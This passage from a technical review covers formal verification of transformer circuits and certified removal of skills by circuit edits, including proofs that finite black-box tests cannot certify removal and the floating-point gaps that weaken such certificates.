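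Somani first tried to discover circuits in the rebuilt model and test them on reserved prompts. Somani could use each reserved set only once, after settling on a circuit. Bracket circuits repeatedly failed on a single example, so Somani changed the selection rule to favour a large worst-case margin over a small circuit. Somani registered the new rule before the last round.

In that round the quote circuit missed one prompt, which was enough to stop the process. The bracket circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads in the model. Both tasks involve detecting an opening symbol and copying its type, so a simple task does not guarantee a small circuit.

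Somani then built a quote circuit instead of looking for one. The prompts from the last round, including the reserved ones, became a fixed list of 1,280. After the program was installed and its two matrices were retrained, the extracted circuit had three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to a program head, and from the head to the scores.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar mechanism that a model learned in training. The model was trained on Python code with most of its weights held at zero. Its first MLP detects quotation marks and classifies their type, and a later attention layer finds the mark and copies the type. This suggests that Somani's design is a natural way to do the task, but not that the rebuilt model used it before the program was installed.

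| Property | Result for the quote circuit |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | 640 prompts change for each of the three edges |
| Robustness | Holds at ε = 0.01, with a smallest radius of 0.01515 |

The figure of 640 is exactly half the prompts. A single chain of edges should give this result if the list contains equal numbers of single and double marks. Cutting any link keeps the type of mark from reaching the output, so the circuit always makes the same choice and is wrong half the time. In that case, the three necessity results all follow from the edges forming a single chain.

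For each prompt, the program head's selection is fixed and the sign of every LeakyReLU input is known, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. The whole check took 66.61 seconds, including 16.04 seconds to prepare the weights and about 0.04 seconds for each of the 1,280 calculations. For eight of the prompts, Somani also gave the solver the full set of equations, with every intermediate value left as a variable, and got the same results.

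### Which of the claims need a solver

None of the four claims about the quote circuit requires a solver to search for anything. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would settle equivalence and invariance, and running it again with each edge deleted would settle necessity. Exact fractions remove rounding error from these finite checks. Robustness, however, covers infinitely many changes to the final activations, so it needs a bound, which the formula for ρ supplies. Somani acknowledges that the construction had reduced verification to arithmetic and that the solver took no measurable time on the final comparisons.

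A solver can be useful even when the number of possible inputs is finite, if nobody has tried them all. Lee and colleagues had a program that labels each number in a list with how often it appears. It passed every sampled test, but the solver Z3 found that it failed on seven copies of the number 4. The program counted all seven but answered "six" because it had no label for "seven", which no training example had required. In a separate model of the same design, exhaustive testing found 42 errors among 335,922 inputs, about one in 8,000.

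But the solver was not always faster than testing every possible input. On a related task, it took around 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven, counting a start marker, and had not finished length eight after eight hours. There are only 279,936 inputs of length eight, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all of them.

Solvers and bound propagation become necessary when a claim covers too many prompts to list, or when a continuous change enters early enough to alter the sign of a LeakyReLU input. The three-edge circuit might allow a broader proof that needs neither these tools nor a list of every prompt, because its output depends only on the positions that the program selects, the tokens there and the fixed weights. If the rule always selects just the opening mark, the other words can't affect the answer. One could then check each type of mark at each of the 1,024 positions in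 the model's context, and the result would cover every prompt with a single opening mark. This would be a compact proof in the sense of Gross and colleagues. Somani claims results only for the 1,280 listed prompts, all of which were available during construction, so there is no held-out test.

The larger gap is between the circuit and the full rebuilt model, because the proof sets all connections outside the circuit to zero. The full model would provably make the same choice as the circuit if those connections changed each final activation by less than the robustness radius of 0.01515. Changes that small are unlikely, because the typical standard deviation of the activations near the output was 0.303 when Somani fixed the scaling, twenty times the radius.

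The method leaves out the rest of the model, which can therefore contain any operations. Somani suggests that the method might work on ordinary models with softmax, but has not tested this. Retraining two matrices may not be enough for behaviours spread across many heads, as in the bracket task. For these, Somani proposes fine-tuning that moves the behaviour into a program head while still guaranteeing that the model gains no new way around it.

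## Proving what happens when a circuit is removed

Most of the checks described so far test whether a circuit is enough to reproduce a network's output. Interpreting a circuit as responsible for only one skill also implies that disabling it should remove that skill and leave the network's other skills intact.

Researchers already edit language models on this basis to make them forget facts or lose capabilities. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports tests in which the robustness of such edits depended greatly on the method used to choose which components to change. *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, an October preprint by Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), instead proves what an edit does to two skills over a whole region of inputs. Neither the circuit matching of Hadad and colleagues nor the output-change bounds of Andric settles this, because a large change in the output can leave a skill working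 and a small one can damage another skill.

Earlier methods for provably editing networks did not use circuits. In a ReLU network, changing a weight alters the network's linear pieces and also moves the boundaries between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, kept the boundaries fixed by using one copy of the weights to decide which neurons are active and another to compute their values. They edited only the second copy, so linear programming could find the smallest change to one layer that corrects infinitely many inputs, such as all the images between a clear digit and a foggy one. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, removed the need to list the linear pieces and extended provable editing to BERT text classifiers. In both methods a solver chooses the new weights, so a successful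 edit is no evidence about the network's mechanism. Uddin and colleagues choose the edit first and use the solver only to check it.

### Removal, preservation and the certified radius

The simplest networks in the study have one hidden ReLU layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and a separate output for each skill. A skill fires when its output is above zero. Skill A is removed over a box of inputs if it fires everywhere in that box in the original network and nowhere in it in the edited network. Skill B is preserved if, in the edited network, it still fires everywhere in one box and still does not fire anywhere in another.

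These claims test an interpretation only if the edit is confined to the proposed circuit. Subtracting a large constant from A's output would also remove A and leave B intact, but it would require no knowledge of how the network computes either one.

To find how far a claim extends, Uddin and colleagues enlarge its box by ε in every direction, stopping at the edge of the input domain. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the claim still holds. A claim that holds for one box holds for every box inside it, so the program can use bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a radius that passed and one that failed. Locating the radius to within 0.001 in a range from 0 to 1 takes at most 12 queries. A query that times out counts as a failure, which can make the reported radius too small but never too large.

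In one toy network, skill B should fire when the second input exceeds 0.5, and the claim covers values from 0.6 to 1. The radius after the edit is 0.0996, so the proof extends almost to 0.5, where the skill should stop firing.

### Why passing every test does not prove removal

Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic, black-box test can certify removal. A black-box test has access only to the network's outputs, and a deterministic test makes the same queries whenever it gets the same answers.

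The proof hides the skill between the tested points. Finitely many points leave gaps, so along the first input x there is some interval from c − w to c + w that contains none of them. Three ReLUs can produce a bump inside this interval:

tent(x) = β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)].

This function is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c and falls back to zero at c + w. It stays at zero after that because the slopes β, −2β and β sum to zero.

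Suppose the edited network's A output is −1 everywhere, and a tester checks x = 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. Add a tent with c = 0.505, w = 0.004 and β = 1,000. The output is still −1 at every tested point, but it is 3 at 0.505, so the skill fires there. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the tent changes none of the answers, so a deterministic tester makes the same queries and reaches the same verdict. Any such tester that approves a successful edit therefore also approves a failed one.

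Uddin and colleagues built an example in which skill A survived an edit meant to remove it, but only in a band of inputs 0.0006 wide. The edit passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points and 300 random tests, and a solver proved that it preserved skill B. The solver then found an input on which skill A still fired. The researchers also looked for such failures in trained networks that were not built to deceive. Among 160 networks with four or five inputs, they found three edits that passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the preservation checks, even though the skill survived somewhere. They found none in the networks with two or three inputs.

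The theorem assumes the tester knows nothing about how steeply the output can change. In the example above, every point lies within 0.005 of a tested one. If the slope could never exceed 100, the output could rise by at most 0.5 between tests, and readings of −1 would prove removal. But a guaranteed limit on the slope has to be derived from the weights, and a grid is practical only for a few inputs. A grid with ten values for each of 448 inputs would have 10⁴⁴⁸ points.

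### What random tests can establish

The theorem does not cover random tests, because nobody can place the tent between points the tester hasn't drawn yet. Random tests can put an upper bound on the size of a pocket they miss. In the three naturally trained failures, two million random points all missed the pocket, which gives 95% confidence that it fills less than 1.5 millionths of the input domain. A set of 1,000 random tests would miss a pocket of that size about 99.85% of the time.

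A random tester that adapts to earlier answers still has this problem. If the region is divided into a million thin slabs, a test with 1,000 queries touches at most 1,000 of them, so at least one slab has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being touched. The test would almost always miss a tent in that slab.

Random tests are better suited to estimating averages. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the result of an intervention experiment as an estimate of an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. The method gives confidence intervals that stay valid even if the researcher checks them repeatedly and stops when satisfied. The researcher can also focus on suspected failures by drawing some samples from the original distribution and the rest from a targeted one. To keep estimating the original average, the method weights each result by the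 sample's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. If half the draws come from the original distribution, no weight exceeds 2.

Asiaee applied this to circuits in GPT-2 small, which is far larger than any network in the study by Uddin and colleagues. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, because the average failure rate can be close to zero even if the model keeps the skill on a small set of inputs. Those inputs hardly matter in typical use, but they do matter if someone is searching for them.

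### An exact solver, then CROWN

The theorem also does not cover analysis of the weights. For piecewise-linear networks, Uddin and colleagues write every weight as an exact fraction and use the SMT solver Z3.

Their exact method extends to a very small "threshold-gate" transformer, which is also piecewise linear. One of the transformer's tasks is to detect whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Encoding each choice of token as a separate case exceeded the time limit at every size. The researchers instead let each position hold any weighted average of the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them), much as Ladner and Althoff did with synonyms. One proof then covers every real sequence and a small amount of noise around each.

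The circuit for skill A in this transformer consists of an attention head and three MLP neurons. Disabling only the attention part or only the MLP part left the skill working, while disabling the whole circuit provably removed it. Disabling the whole circuit also reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125. An accuracy test would probably have missed this loss, because B still worked on every ordinary input.

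The exact method does not scale far. For the unedited model with one head, activations of eight numbers and sequences of six tokens, a proof with noise took 230 seconds. When the activations were widened to 12 numbers, the proof attempt exceeded the 300-second limit. Lengthening the sequences to eight tokens made the enlarged region too loose for a proof.

This solver cannot handle softmax or LayerNorm, so the researchers switched to CROWN for a standard transformer. To check that they had set up both tools correctly, they ran them on the same toy network. Both tools gave the same radii, 0.5 for removal and 0.0996 for preservation. The match at 0.5 is probably less informative, because the exact solver elsewhere certified removal in that network out to at least 0.6, which suggests that the search simply stopped at 0.5.

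| Model | Method | Dimensions that vary | Radius for removing A | Radius for preserving B (before the edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, 16 hidden neurons, separate circuits | Exact | 2 | At least 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996) |
| Toy network, 16 hidden neurons, overlapping circuits | Exact | 2 | At least 0.6 | 0.0961 (0.0961) |
| ReLU network with hidden layers of 12 and 8 | Exact | 3 | At least 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938) |
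| Threshold-gate transformer, 8 wide, 2 heads | Exact | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344) |
| Modular-addition transformer, 8 wide, 2 heads | Exact | 40 | At least 0.05 | At least 0.002 |
| Softmax and LayerNorm transformer, 64 wide, 4 heads, 2 layers | CROWN | 448 | At least 0.0091 | At least 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

CROWN gives only a lower limit on the true radius. To find an upper limit, Uddin and colleagues used projected gradient attacks, which repeatedly adjust an input in the direction that most weakens the claim while keeping it inside the ball. If an attack succeeds at some radius, the true radius cannot be larger. Attacks found counterexamples to the removal claim at 0.03 and to the two preservation claims at 0.05 and 0.1. The true radii could therefore be up to about 3, 6 and 10 times the certified ones. The researchers attribute these gaps to loose bounds, but an attack can also miss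 a counterexample, so a better attack might narrow the gaps by lowering the upper limits.

The 448 dimensions are roughly nine times the 48 that the exact solver could handle, but the two results differ in other ways. Uddin and colleagues claim to cover every possible prompt only for the exact proofs. In the softmax transformer, a greedy search found no separable set of heads and neurons for skill A, so they blocked attention at particular positions instead. That certificate proves the effect of the intervention but doesn't test a circuit. The only transformers in which they proved the effect of disabling a circuit have activations of eight numbers.

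### Silenced skills and leftover information

An output that stays below zero may still depend on the input that used to trigger the skill. To measure this, Uddin and colleagues gave the solver two copies of the edited network, with inputs that differ only in the feature the skill is supposed to ignore. They bounded the difference between the two A outputs.

In the toy network with separate circuits, disabling the circuit cut this difference from 22 to less than 0.001. In the network with overlapping circuits, it fell only from 63 to 10, although the solver had certified removal. Some route from the forbidden feature to the output remained outside the circuit. In the threshold-gate transformer, the difference was exactly zero.

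The method used to disable a circuit also affects how well other skills survive. Steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations instead of switching components off. In the toy network with separate circuits, switching off the circuit left skill B's radius unchanged at 0.0996. Steering with the difference between average activations reduced it to 0.0656 at a dose of 16, and larger doses eventually broke the skill. On the threshold-gate transformer, no dose of steering both removed A and preserved B.

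A skill removed by one dose can return at a larger one. Suppose three neurons have constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and output A is 4 times the first, minus 4 times the second, plus 2 times the third, minus 1. The output is 1, so the skill fires. Subtracting 1 from each neuron's input gives 0 − 4 + 4 − 1 = −1, which removes the skill. Subtracting 2 gives 0 − 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the skill returns, because the larger dose also silences the second neuron, which had been lowering the output.

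### Rounding and slack

The exact certificates apply to a network that computes with real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds after each operation. Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim with no margin. The solver correctly proved it for the real-number network, but the program violated it by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region.

Adding slack to the claim solves this. One proves that the output is at most −γ instead of at most 0. If rounding can change the output by no more than γ, the running program's output is still at most 0. The researchers estimate that rounding in their models changes the output by at most about 10⁻¹³. They used a slack of 10⁻⁹ for the toy network and 10⁻⁶ for the threshold-gate transformer, but report none for the softmax transformer.

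In a larger or maliciously designed network, rounding can matter much more. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors can be larger than small differences between the scores. A formally verified certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of these Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same search found no such failures in the original network. Murray's remedy is to prove a bound on the particular network's rounding error over the whole input region and require the margin to cover that as well.

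The slack also has to be large enough for the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that correct bounds on the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one, because precision and the order of operations affect the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The rounding estimate of Uddin and colleagues assumes 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative rounding error is about 500 million times larger. If their estimate grew in proportion, it would reach about 0.00005, more than their largest slack.

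### Which skills can have a certificate

The certified radii measure noise in the embeddings. In the softmax transformer, replacing one token with its nearest alternative moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover rewording a prompt. The exact proofs cover every sequence, but only for models with tiny vocabularies and sequences of a few tokens.

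A larger model would also have many more skills to preserve. Each preservation proof covers only one named skill, so an edit could still damage a skill that nobody had listed.

The most serious obstacle is the specification. Every skill in the study has an exact rule, such as comparing the numbers of two kinds of quotation mark or adding two numbers modulo 5, so a computer can decide whether the skill is present. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful capabilities have no such rule, and that people disagree about whether a given output is harmful. They suggest that future work would first need a way to decide, or at least estimate, whether an output exhibits the capability. A trained classifier could do this, but the proof would then establish only that the classifier never detects the skill in the region. The skill could count as removed even if the model still produced harmful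 outputs that the classifier missed.
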